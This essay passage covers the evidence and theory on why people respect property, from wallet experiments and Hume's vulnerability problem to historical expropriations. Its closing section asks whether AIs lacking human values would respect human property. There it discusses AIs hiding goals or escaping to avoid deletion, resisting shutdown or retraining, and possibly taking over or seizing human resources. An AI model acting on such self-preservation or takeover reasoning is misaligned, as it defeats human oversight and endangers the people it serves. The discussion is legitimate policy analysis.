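The players in those games dealt with the same people for an hour or two and could retaliate. In 2019 the economist Alain Cohn and colleagues published a test of strangers who would probably never meet. Their assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, usually a key, and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also contained money worth about $13. The researchers recorded whether anyone wrote to the owner.

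People contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time when the wallet had no money and 51 per cent of the time when it did, even though self-interest would give them more reason to keep a wallet with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried about $94, and the rates were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one. Neither the public nor a group of professional economists had predicted that the rate would rise with the amount of money.

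The key helps to explain why. It was useless to the finder but valuable to the owner, and people were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key. They seem to have cared somewhat about the owner. Survey respondents also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, so many finders may have wanted to avoid thinking of themselves as thieves.

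The finders were employees at work, who knew that someone had seen them accept the wallet, so fear of trouble could explain part of the result. But Cohn and colleagues found no sign that security cameras or nearby coworkers made much difference. Failing to email the owner also isn't the same as theft. When other researchers repeated the study in China, where the original response rates had been very low, they found that many people who hadn't written had kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how common dishonesty is. Still, people were more likely to write when the wallet contained money, which is hard to explain without some internalised norm.

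### Games in which people can take

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In 2007 the economist John List gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. When dictators could only give, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only 10 per cent gave anything and over 60 per cent took something, so much of the apparent generosity came from the choices on offer. Dictators showed more respect for the other player's money when both players had earned their money by working. Only 28 per cent then took any, and about two thirds neither gave nor took.

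Restraint of this kind also depends on the institutions people live under. Before 2009, villagers in much of rural Benin, in West Africa, held land under unwritten local custom. A reform then recorded who had rights to which plot and made those rights enforceable in court. Only 300 of the 576 eligible villages could take part, so the government chose them by lottery, which makes villages with and without the reform comparable. Fabbri and Dari-Mattiacci (2021), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Property*, later had villagers play an anonymous game in which they could take another person's money at no cost. People from villages with the reform took a share 40 to 60 per cent smaller than people from villages without it.

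The reform hadn't made people measurably more altruistic, and Fabbri and Dari-Mattiacci found no evidence that wealth, education or access to credit explained the difference. They conclude that formal property made people more willing to respect what belongs to others. If they are right, courts and land registers both deter theft and change how people feel about taking what isn't theirs. It also means that this feeling isn't fixed at birth, since less than ten years of different rules changed it considerably.

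### When the police disappear

On 7 October 1969 the police in Montreal went on strike for about sixteen hours. Robbers held up six banks, and crowds looted about a hundred shops. A taxi drivers' protest against a rival company turned into a gun battle, in which a provincial policeman died. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who lived there as a teenager, later wrote that the strike ended his belief in anarchism.

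The police in Denmark were absent for much longer. The German occupiers arrested them in September 1944, and the country had only improvised watchmen until the war ended. According to the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes, robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to about a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, didn't rise noticeably. This is good evidence that incentives affect whether people respect property, since the increase was mainly in crimes that had become safer to commit. Hardship that winter doesn't easily explain the difference, because it should have encouraged embezzlement too.

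The sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl studied police strikes in eleven American cities in the 1970s and found no consistent effect on reported crime. New York had very little looting in the blackout of 1965, but in the blackout of 1977 people looted or damaged about 1,600 shops. Darkness hindered the police in both blackouts, so something else must have changed. By 1977 the city was poorer and many residents were angrier, and some of them probably expected others to loot.

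Those expectations matter because looting is partly a coordination game. The police can arrest one person who smashes a window, but when five hundred people do it at once, each is unlikely to be arrested. A neighbourhood can therefore go from almost no theft to a great deal in one evening without anyone's values changing much. Seeing neighbours loot may also make it feel less wrong. The sociologists Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli argued in the 1960s that looting is common in riots, where local people often approve of it, and rare after natural disasters, even though the police may be just as busy then. Even in Montreal, most of the city's more than a million people stole nothing, though many of them were at home, away from the shops.

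### People with little empathy

If people respect property because of their feelings, those who lack some of those feelings should steal more. Psychopathy is the closest thing to a test of this. Psychologists define it as a combination of little empathy or guilt, shallow emotions, manipulation and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Common estimates are that about 1 per cent of men in the general population and 15 to 25 per cent of male prisoners in North America are psychopaths. If the figure for prisoners is 20 per cent, psychopaths are about 25 times as likely as other men to be in prison.

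That overstates the effect of lacking empathy. The standard checklist for psychopathy, by the psychologist Robert Hare, gives points for juvenile delinquency and for committing many kinds of crime, so psychopathy and crime are linked partly by definition. The items on impulsive and antisocial behaviour also tend to predict later violence better than the items on coldness. In 2014 David Vachon and colleagues combined many studies and found that lack of empathy was only weakly related to aggression. Researchers know less about theft. Prison files show that many psychopaths have stolen, but not how often a cold, patient and careful person steals when he could get away with it.

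This matters because repeated play restrains only people who care about the future. An impulsive man may take a bicycle in front of a policeman, but we learn little from his arrest about a calculating agent, who would have waited until the policeman left. A cold, patient person may steal only when nobody will find out, and so never appear in the statistics.

Psychopaths also live among people who aren't like them. Their neighbours report thefts, testify in court and sometimes chase a thief at their own risk, which gives a psychopath more reason to behave than he would have among other psychopaths. But those neighbours are also trusting, which can let a few cheats do well. Nobody has observed a town of psychopaths, so we don't know whether its residents would set up property rules or follow them. At most, the evidence suggests that people with little empathy can often respect property when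 others enforce it, but are more likely than average to violate it.

### Whether decency towards strangers is a mistake

Some theorists doubt that returning lost wallets or behaving honestly in dictator games shows real concern for others. In 2011 the psychologist Andrew Delton and colleagues proposed that such behaviour evolved because people can't be sure that an encounter is a one-off. Their explanation works even if one-off encounters were common among our ancestors, whereas an older argument held that they were rare.

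The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why. Being decent to someone you will never meet again loses you 2. Being selfish in a repeated game loses you 16 if the other player cooperates until betrayed and each further round is 90 per cent likely. So you should cooperate whenever the chance that the game is a repeated one is more than one in nine. Someone who is 85 per cent sure she will never see a stranger again should still treat him well. In Delton and colleagues' simulations, agents evolved to cooperate even when they had evidence that the encounter was probably a one-off.

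Defenders of the social-preference view, such as Bowles and Gintis, reply that many people are decent even when an experimenter guarantees anonymity. But in 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues reported that many people who cooperated in a standard experiment did the same when playing with computers, which can't benefit. This makes the reply less convincing, because some apparent kindness may be confusion about the game. Matthew Zefferman argued in 2014 that Delton's model explains one-off cooperation less well once it includes people who can learn local norms.

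For property, the results from Benin seem to favour learned norms. Recording who owns which field reduced taking by about half, even though it doesn't make people more likely to meet an anonymous partner from a game again. Delton's theory might still explain why humans have feelings that a norm can build on. The two sides disagree mainly about how those feelings evolved.

### How much each explains

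Internalised norms explain a lot of individual behaviour. In List's experiment, nearly three quarters of people left a stranger's earnings alone when they could have taken some without penalty. However, an experimenter was keeping records, and the sums were small. No one has run the same test with an amount as large as a year's salary.

But property can be insecure even if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that each of the fifty people who pass the unlocked bicycle has only a 2 per cent chance of taking it. The bicycle then has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of still being there after all fifty have passed. For the owner to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, each passer-by's chance of taking it would have to be about 0.1 per cent. No experiment has found people to be that honest when taking is safe, so incentives must account for much of the security that owners have.

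The incentives would in turn be much weaker without the norms because, as Lindsay argued, punishment works only while there are few offenders to catch. This matters most in a large city, where people can't rely on gossip as the whalers did.

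## Whether a property convention protects those who cannot defend themselves

The bicycle is safer because its owner could respond to a theft by fighting, complaining, calling the police or refusing to deal with the thief again. Some owners can't do any of these things, so the safety of their property depends on how other people treat them.

In section 3 of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could have no property we had to respect, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

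### Why Hume's account leaves them out

In Hume's theory, people respect property in return for the same restraint from others. If some creatures were too weak to take anything from us, we would gain nothing by promising to leave their things alone. Hume thought the duty to respect property comes only from the rule's usefulness, so we would have no such duty toward them. He applied the same reasoning to shipwrecked sailors, who may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking whose it is.

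The hawk–dove game leads to the same answer. An intruder normally yields to an owner because he would lose 3 on average by fighting. But if the owner can neither win nor hurt him, he gets the full 4 by fighting, so respecting such an owner isn't an equilibrium. Repeating the game doesn't help, since the owner still couldn't punish him next time.

Hume thought that humans do stand in this relation to animals, but he was more careful about people. He wrote that Europeans had been "tempted to imagine" themselves equally far above the native peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. In many nations men had barred women from owning property, though he believed women could usually break up the men's alliance. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, mentions children, people with disabilities and future generations as other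 possible members of this vulnerable group.

Hume thought that the boundary of justice could expand. Rules that begin within a family spread to a society of several families, and then to other societies once they start to trade. But the boundary expands only as far as people are useful to each other, so the rules don't protect creatures with nothing to offer.

That leaves humanity, by which Hume meant natural sympathy. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, defends him on this point. Hume thought that a father is obliged to care for his children and a rich man to help the destitute. Sugden sees no sign that Hume considered these duties weaker than the duty to repay a debt, only that they come from a different feeling. This is a good defence of Hume as a moral philosopher, but it raises a problem for the convention view of property. A convention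 can explain why strong people respect each other's things, but they may respect the things of the weak only because they have the kind of feelings that nativists describe.

### Gauthier's version of the problem

The philosopher David Gauthier tried in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to derive morality from rational choice among people who may care nothing for one another. He argued that such people would agree to limit their pursuit of gain if others did the same, because cooperation would leave each of them better off. He also required that nobody enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making someone else worse off. This condition seems to rule out robbery, but it binds only those who expect to cooperate, and a strong person has no reason to seek an agreement with someone who can't give him anything.

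Gauthier accepted this result, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In a passage quoted in Van Schoelandt (2022), *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, he asked readers who found this intuitively wrong what weight their intuitions could have if morality is to be part of rational choice.

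Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that a person can be vulnerable in two ways, by having too little to contribute or by posing no threat. Suppose three people produce 30 units of food and eat 10 each. If a fourth person who can produce only 4 joins them and all four share equally, each gets 8.5. The first three would each have more if they excluded him, even though he contributes something.

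For property, it matters more whether someone poses a threat. A frail man who owns an orchard may only need other people to stay out of it, not to share their food with him. This asks much less of them, since they give up only the apples they could have stolen, but purely self-interested neighbours would still want a reason to agree.

### What defenders of the theory reply

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf gives the most developed reply in *Strategic Justice* (2019). In his model, people meet repeatedly in pairs, and one of each pair has a good to divide. Sometimes the partner is active and can destroy the good if he dislikes his share. At other times he is inactive and has to take what he gets. If people follow the rule of giving half to any partner who has kept the rule and nothing to one who has broken it, everyone does better than if people shared only with active partners, because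 everyone is inactive some of the time. In one version, a person who only ever has to share with inactive partners still gains from the rule if he is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

Eriksson replies that this works only while nobody knows who will always be inactive. Once people can identify the permanently helpless, they can exclude them and share the same amount among fewer people. Punishment could force people to include them, as it could enforce almost any rule, but the model doesn't show why self-interested people would choose this one.

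Sugden makes a similar point with a different game, in which workers collect money for whoever is sick. A worker who doesn't pay when he should loses his "good standing", and the others won't help him when he is sick. Suppose the group also includes people who can never pay but are always treated as being in good standing. A worker who refuses to help them loses his own claim to help, so if there are few enough of them, every worker does best to contribute. But Sugden doubts that this counts as mutual advantage, because self-interested people would never have made such a pact with someone who couldn't repay them. He thinks workers might include the helpless out of humanity, or because they extend a familiar rule slightly. Once they have done so, self-interest is enough to keep the rule going.

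A convention can protect helpless owners if strong people punish each other for robbing them. This seems to me the most promising answer for property too, but it depends on history. A convention need not protect the helpless from the start, and the strong might later switch to a rule that excludes them.

Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics often treat as one: that a theory of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee to, and that it probably won't. Vanderschraaf answers the first with his model. Van Schoelandt concedes that no such theory can offer a guarantee, and leaves the third complaint to further research. Cohen (2016) is more optimistic, arguing in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that this kind of theory can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and decent treatment for many animals.

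Another suggestion is that the strong will protect the weak people they love. Eriksson objects that this covers only those whom a strong person loves. A severely disabled man, for example, may lose his protection when his parents die.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that self-interested people have a reason not to take property from the weak, even if they don't care about the weak and the weak have nothing to offer them. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win a war. He thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the answer, but the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those who kept theirs would find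 less to buy.

The trillion dollars in this example comes to only about $3,000 for each of the other Americans, most of whom would be risking far more than that. Alaskans are also very similar to the people who would be robbing them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that the fear might not spread if the victims produced nothing and the robbers all did useful work. The robbers could then see themselves as a separate group and feel safe.

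The disagreement depends on a simple condition, which this reference illustrates with its own invented numbers. Several strong parties each hold wealth of 100. If they rob the weak together, each makes a one-time gain of 5. But the robbery may make all property less safe, so that from next year each strong party runs a higher risk of losing its own 100. Each party multiplies future losses by 0.95 for every year of delay.

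If the yearly risk rises by one percentage point, each party expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1 a year. In this year's terms that comes to

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19.

Nobody sensible gives up 19 to gain 5. But if a clear line between the groups keeps the rise to a tenth of a point, the expected loss is only 1.9 and the robbery pays. The two sides balance when the risk rises by about 0.26 of a point. (The sum assumes that a party which loses its wealth has rebuilt it by the following year. If each could lose everything only once, the two losses would be about 16 and 1.9, which changes nothing important.)

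More generally, robbery pays if

*G* > (*rW* + *T*) × *d*/(1 − *d*),

where *G* is the gain, *r* the rise in yearly risk, *W* the robber's own wealth, *T* what he loses each year because people trade and invest less, and *d* the weight he puts on next year compared with this one.

| Case | Gain | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises by 1 point | 5 | 19 | No |
| Risk rises by 0.1 point | 5 | 1.9 | Yes |
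| Risk rises by 0.1 point, and 0.2 a year in lost trade | 5 | 5.7 | No |
| Risk rises by 1 point, but the weak are richer | 25 | 19 | Yes |
| Risk rises by 1 point, but next year counts for only 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

Assadi's argument holds only if the loot is small compared with the robbers' own wealth, the robbers are patient, and either fear of robbery spreads or a good deal of trade is lost. How far the fear spreads depends on how sharp the line is between the victims and everyone else, and on whether the people on the safe side expect to stay there. Assadi notes that workers who rob the retired know they will be old themselves one day, and makes the same point about AIs that expect newer ones to make them obsolete. But people who rob members of another race can be fairly sure that they won't change race, so they have less reason to fear the same treatment.

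The condition also treats the strong as if they decided together. Suppose instead that there are ten of them and one could take the whole loot of 50 for himself. He would expect to lose only 19, so he would take it, although the ten together would lose 190. Fear restrains him only if the other nine are prepared to stop him. They have a strong interest in doing so, but each would rather leave the trouble and danger to someone else.

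Brian Barry thought history supported the pessimistic view. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry (1989) rejected Hume's view as a theory of justice but found it impressive as a prediction of when moral rules will restrain people. He thought it explained why victors have enslaved and plundered the vanquished, and why European settlers almost exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia. Assadi thinks people often exaggerate how much conquerors took. The individual cases partly support both Barry and Assadi.

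### Russia and India, where the damage spread

Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized grain from the peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60 per cent of their people. He called it perhaps the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, who reconstructed Russia's national income for the period, also found that these years were the worst of the country's twentieth century. But their figures also include the effects of a world war and a civil war. Armies fought over the coalfields, the railways broke down and foreign governments blockaded the ports, so confiscation was not the only cause of the collapse.

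The best evidence for Assadi is that many peasant households sowed less when officials took whatever grain they had beyond their needs. In 1921 Lenin replaced the seizures with a fixed tax and let peasants sell the rest, and within about five years farm output was close to its pre-war level. The line between victims and everyone else had been very blurred, because the state began by seizing property from landlords and factory owners but soon took from anyone with spare grain.

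Even so, the takers' main problem was a shortage of things to take, not a fear of being robbed themselves. The lesson also didn't last. From 1929 Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms and took their land and animals. A severe famine followed, but he stayed in power.

In British India, the princes had the most to lose. Assadi correctly points out that the British didn't confiscate everything and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Princes still ruled about two fifths of the country's area when British rule ended. But the British had earlier tried to take more. Lord Dalhousie, who governed for the East India Company from 1848 to 1856, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons. In 1856 he annexed the large kingdom of Awadh on the grounds that its ruler governed badly, and officials then took many villages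 from its great landholders.

The next year much of northern India rebelled. The revolt began among the Company's soldiers, who had other grievances. But the widowed queen of Jhansi, whose state Dalhousie had annexed, became one of its leaders, and many landholders in Awadh joined. Most princes stayed loyal or kept out of it. After the British won, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and said she wanted no more territory. Thomas Metcalf's *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964) describes how the government turned to princes and landlords as allies and gave most of the Awadh landholders their estates back.

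This case is the closest to what Assadi describes, because the annexations alarmed other owners and the British stopped. But those owners commanded soldiers and thousands of tenants. They could make their resentment felt, so Hume would have expected the British to treat them with some care. The British also kept heavily taxing Indian farmers, who were much less able to resist.

### Cherokee, Tasmanians and enslaved Americans

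By the 1820s the Cherokee of the south-eastern United States had farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the federal government. A few owned plantations and slaves. In 1830 Congress passed President Andrew Jackson's Indian Removal Act. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, and its laws barred Cherokee people from testifying against whites in court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the ruling. In 1838 the army drove out about 16,000 people. Perhaps 4,000 died as a result, though estimates vary widely.

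Assadi argues that this wasn't clearly rational even for the takers because, he says, Jackson abandoned Thomas Jefferson's gentler policy, other tribes stopped trusting American offers, and costly wars followed. The war against the Seminole in Florida, who also resisted removal, supports him. It lasted seven years, about 1,500 U.S. soldiers died, and the government spent at least $30 million. But Assadi overstates the contrast with Jefferson, whose administration promised Georgia in 1802 that it would buy out Indian claims within the state. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that if a tribe went to war, the government should seize all its land and drive it across the Mississippi.

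Most of the federal taxpayers who funded removal and the soldiers who carried it out did not gain from it. The land went to settlers, cotton planters and land speculators. There is also little sign that white owners expected to lose their own property next, since sales of federal land to private buyers peaked in 1836, in the middle of the removals. Conscience and respect for treaties nearly stopped the policy, and the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97.

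The Cherokee case is also hard for Assadi because he thinks such expropriation mostly happens between groups that don't share a legal system. The Cherokee had gone a long way towards joining the Americans' legal system and had won in its highest court.

He regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when British settlers arrived in 1803. According to the historian Nicholas Clements, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists in the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s, and colonists killed at least 600 Aboriginal people. The government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. Most of them died there, many from lung diseases, and 47 were left by 1847.

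Historians have good reason to doubt Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, working for the government with Aboriginal guides, persuaded the remaining bands to surrender. Henry Reynolds argues that they thought they had made a treaty. In 1846 some survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country by agreement. Assadi's account also suggests that the Tasmanians died out, but thousands of their descendants are alive today. He is right about the incentives, though. The colonists lost lives and money in the war but gained an island's worth of grazing land. The government went on granting land to settlers, who had no reason to think it would treat them as it had treated the Tasmanians.

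American slavery is the strongest evidence that a sharp line between people whose property is protected and people whose property is not can last. For about two centuries, whites in the South took enslaved people's freedom and nearly everything they produced, while property among whites was as secure as almost anywhere in the world. A 1662 Virginia law gave children their mother's status, free or enslaved, which left little doubt about who was on which side. By 1860 almost four million people were enslaved, and their market value exceeded that of all the country's railways and factories.

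It did have economic costs for the takers. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that slaveholders had little reason to build up the towns and schools around them, because their wealth was in enslaved people, whom they could move to wherever cotton grew best. But these were losses to the region, and many planters were very rich.

Unlike Hume's creatures, enslaved people were not weak by nature. In Haiti they had rebelled and destroyed the regime that held them. Southern states kept enslaved people weak by organising patrols and, in many places, making it a crime to teach them to read. Georgia's ban on Cherokee testimony weakened the Cherokee in a similar way. These cases support Van Schoelandt's suggestion to study the conditions that create vulnerability. If a group can be robbed only while it is disarmed, uneducated and unable to go to court, the robbers have a reason to keep it that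 way.

Eric Foner showed in *Free Soil, Free Labor, Free Men* (1970) that many northerners who cared little for black people eventually came to believe that slavery threatened free white workers too. The war that followed killed at least 600,000 soldiers, and slaveholders lost the people they had claimed as property, almost always without compensation. But a planter who ignored that risk in 1750 would still have profited, and so would his children.

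### What economists have measured

Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, studied large German companies whose Jewish managers lost their posts under the Nazis. The proportion of managers who were Jewish fell by about a third in 1933 and was almost zero by 1938, according to a summary from the Cato Institute. Companies that lost Jewish managers had lasting falls in share prices, dividends and returns. The total loss in market value was about 1.8 per cent of a year's national income.

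That is a large loss from removing a small number of people, but it reflects the loss of their skill and connections, not the cost to Germany of seizing Jewish homes and businesses or any fear the seizures caused among other owners. The historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner have argued that most non-Jewish industrialists kept their firms and could still turn down government contracts. The regime did rob others, including trade unions and political opponents. This fits the warning that Assadi takes from the pastor Martin Niemöller, who had supported Hitler until the persecution reached members of his own church. But most Germans whom the Nazis counted as Aryan had little reason to fear for their property so long as they stayed out of politics, and some bought Jewish goods cheaply.

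Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, people of Muslim descent who had become Christians, between 1609 and 1614. Chaney and Hornbeck (2016) found in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era* that total output fell in the districts they had left, while output per head rose, as expected when fewer people work the same land. Some effects were still present in 1786. Local lords lost their tenants, and in Valencia the Crown helped the lords by cutting the interest they owed. Part of the loss therefore fell on their creditors, whose property had nothing to do with the Moriscos.

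In both countries the victims did valuable work, so part of the damage came from losing them. Neither case shows what happens when the victims live on what they own. The closest match may be the English monasteries, which lived largely on rents until Henry VIII closed them between 1536 and 1540. He took their land and sold much of it. In the north, tens of thousands of people rebelled, partly because of rumours that he would also take the treasures of their parish churches. His son's government later did take many of them. But lay landowners bought monastic land eagerly and felt safe enough to keep it even when a Catholic queen came to the throne. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found in 2021 that parishes where monasteries had drawn more income later had more textile mills and more people working outside farming. Fear spread only to other church property, and the economy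 doesn't seem to have suffered much.

Weak owners sometimes keep their property because someone stronger has his own reasons to restrain the people who want it. In colonial Mexico, Spanish settlers wanted indigenous land, but the Crown collected tribute from indigenous communities and didn't want the settlers to become too powerful. Galan analysed court records in *Crown Versus Settler Colonialism in Mexico* and concluded that royal judges kept settlers from taking some of that land. Regions where the Crown had more power over the settlers were more prosperous then and still are. A court also sided with the Cherokee, but the president wanted them removed from their land.

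## Whether AIs without human values would respect human property

AIs may one day do nearly all the work and hold most of the power, while humans still own houses, land and shares that they couldn't defend. Humans would then be in much the same position as the weak creatures Hume imagined. Several writers argue that AIs would leave human property alone even if they cared nothing for its owners, because AIs will need secure property among themselves. Critics reply that AIs could respect each other's property and still take what humans own.

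### Law instead of shared values

Guive Assadi recommends an early version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson's "Prefer Law to Values" (2009). Hanson compared a future full of very capable robots to a foreign country where you have to retire. You would have few skills to sell there, so you would mainly want the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to leave your savings alone, and their other values would matter much less. He thought that if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, humans could live well on what they owned.

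The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that AIs without human values would respect human property, because she expected law to stop protecting humans once AIs were far more powerful. She partly changed her mind after asking what keeps law stable now. On her account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever somebody strong robs somebody weak, so even a gang that is stronger than its victim faces a group stronger than itself.

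Grace thought that two of the forces holding this arrangement together would work on any agents. Anyone who wants to break it must secretly recruit a majority, and each person he approaches has reason to report him. And once a majority has robbed one minority, its members have to wonder which of them will be next. She thought AIs might lack two other forces, compassion and the tendency to go along with everyone else. She suspected that compassion explains only a small part of law's stability, since societies usually treat even hated minorities better than she would expect them to without law. But she hadn't looked into this extensively, and the treatment of the Cherokee and of enslaved Americans counts against her view.

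Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, put more weight on the losses from conflict. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes his practical case for giving AIs legal freedoms, which Barnett (2025) mentions in the later *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. The practical case starts with AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to take over the world. Their owners can alter or delete them at any time, so they have reason to hide their goals or escape. If they could own things and make contracts, they could pursue the same goals openly, and they would risk losing what they already had if they fought.

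### A game before and after AIs can own things

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this idea as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If it pursues its own goals, the developer has reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to prevent that, permanently if possible. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. The first payoff in each cell goes to the humans.

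| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by not attacking. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be switched off would help much on its own either. It gives AIs something only by taking it from humans, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it later.

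They argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would work better because both sides gain from trade. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

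| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so this is now a coordination game. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, and you think the other side will trade with probability *q*. You expect 6,000*q* from trading and 1,000 + 4,000*q* from attacking, so trading is better only if *q* is above one half. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

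The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only for extremely patient players. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A player who values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's would have to gain more than 250 a year from trade to exceed the same total. The numbers are only illustrative, but peace in this model requires AIs to gain a lot each year from trade with humans, compared with what they could seize.

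### Assadi's version

Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want anything from humans, who could live entirely off income from their property. In his version, AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next is enough to stop them from taking humans' property. He also argues that if AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to share their pay, so it would have more reason to build AIs that want to share.

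Filan, his AXRP interviewer, objected that a company able to do that could presumably give its AIs whatever values it liked, so humans wouldn't need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, meaning they will want what their makers intended. But he expects later ones to drift as people and AIs copy and change them, and he wants secure property to be in place by then.

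Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI companies, so he and Barnett both have a commercial interest in AI progress. When Filan asked about the risk of something like human extinction or slavery, Assadi's personal guess was still 5 to 10 per cent if people follow his advice, and maybe twice that if they don't.

### One dominant AI or many

The arguments from trade and from the fear of being next fail in different situations.

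| | AIs gain from human work | AIs don't need human work |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent AIs | Both arguments can apply | Only the fear of being next can apply |
| One dominant AI | Only the gains from trade can apply | Neither applies |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the scenario in the bottom row is quite possible. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say one AI might make a breakthrough and dominate its competitors. Several AIs could also merge, or build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals. They admit it is hard to predict whether there will be one AI or many, but think a plan for human survival shouldn't depend on the answer.

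Assadi agrees that property rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could do everything by itself. The traditional route to such an AI is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. Assadi gives this a 5 to 10 per cent chance, which is separate from his estimate for catastrophe. He bases it on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Better software lets AIs do more research, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years. But chips and data were also increasing in those years, whereas during an explosion AIs would have to use the chips they had and produce their own data.

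Slower progress wouldn't guarantee many independent AIs, since one company's model can run as millions of copies with the same goals. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first human-level AI will amount to a single decision-maker. Having only a few independent AIs would also be dangerous. Grace pointed out that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could.

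Having many AIs creates its own risk, because one robbery might set off others. Filan asked Assadi to imagine that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to take human property. If 200 such AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 63 per cent. Assadi told AXRP that other AIs might stop the first one to protect the system, though each might leave that to the others.

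### What trade can protect

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs better than humans at everything might still have a use for human workers, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice, a lawyer, charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because she would lose $500 in fees by doing the taxes herself. Similarly, AIs that were short of computer chips might pay humans to look after their machines and save the chips for harder work.

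Whether AIs without human values would respect human property depends on which resources the AIs are short of. People can live without computer chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

Yudkowsky (2024) goes further in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, arguing that comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade if both go on existing, but not that a stronger party gains more from trading with a weaker one than from taking its land. Suppose a woman's work is worth 30 a year to AIs, and the land she lives on could power machines that produce 100 a year. AIs would gain by hiring her, but they would gain more by taking the land. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived because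 the horses' work no longer always paid for their hay.

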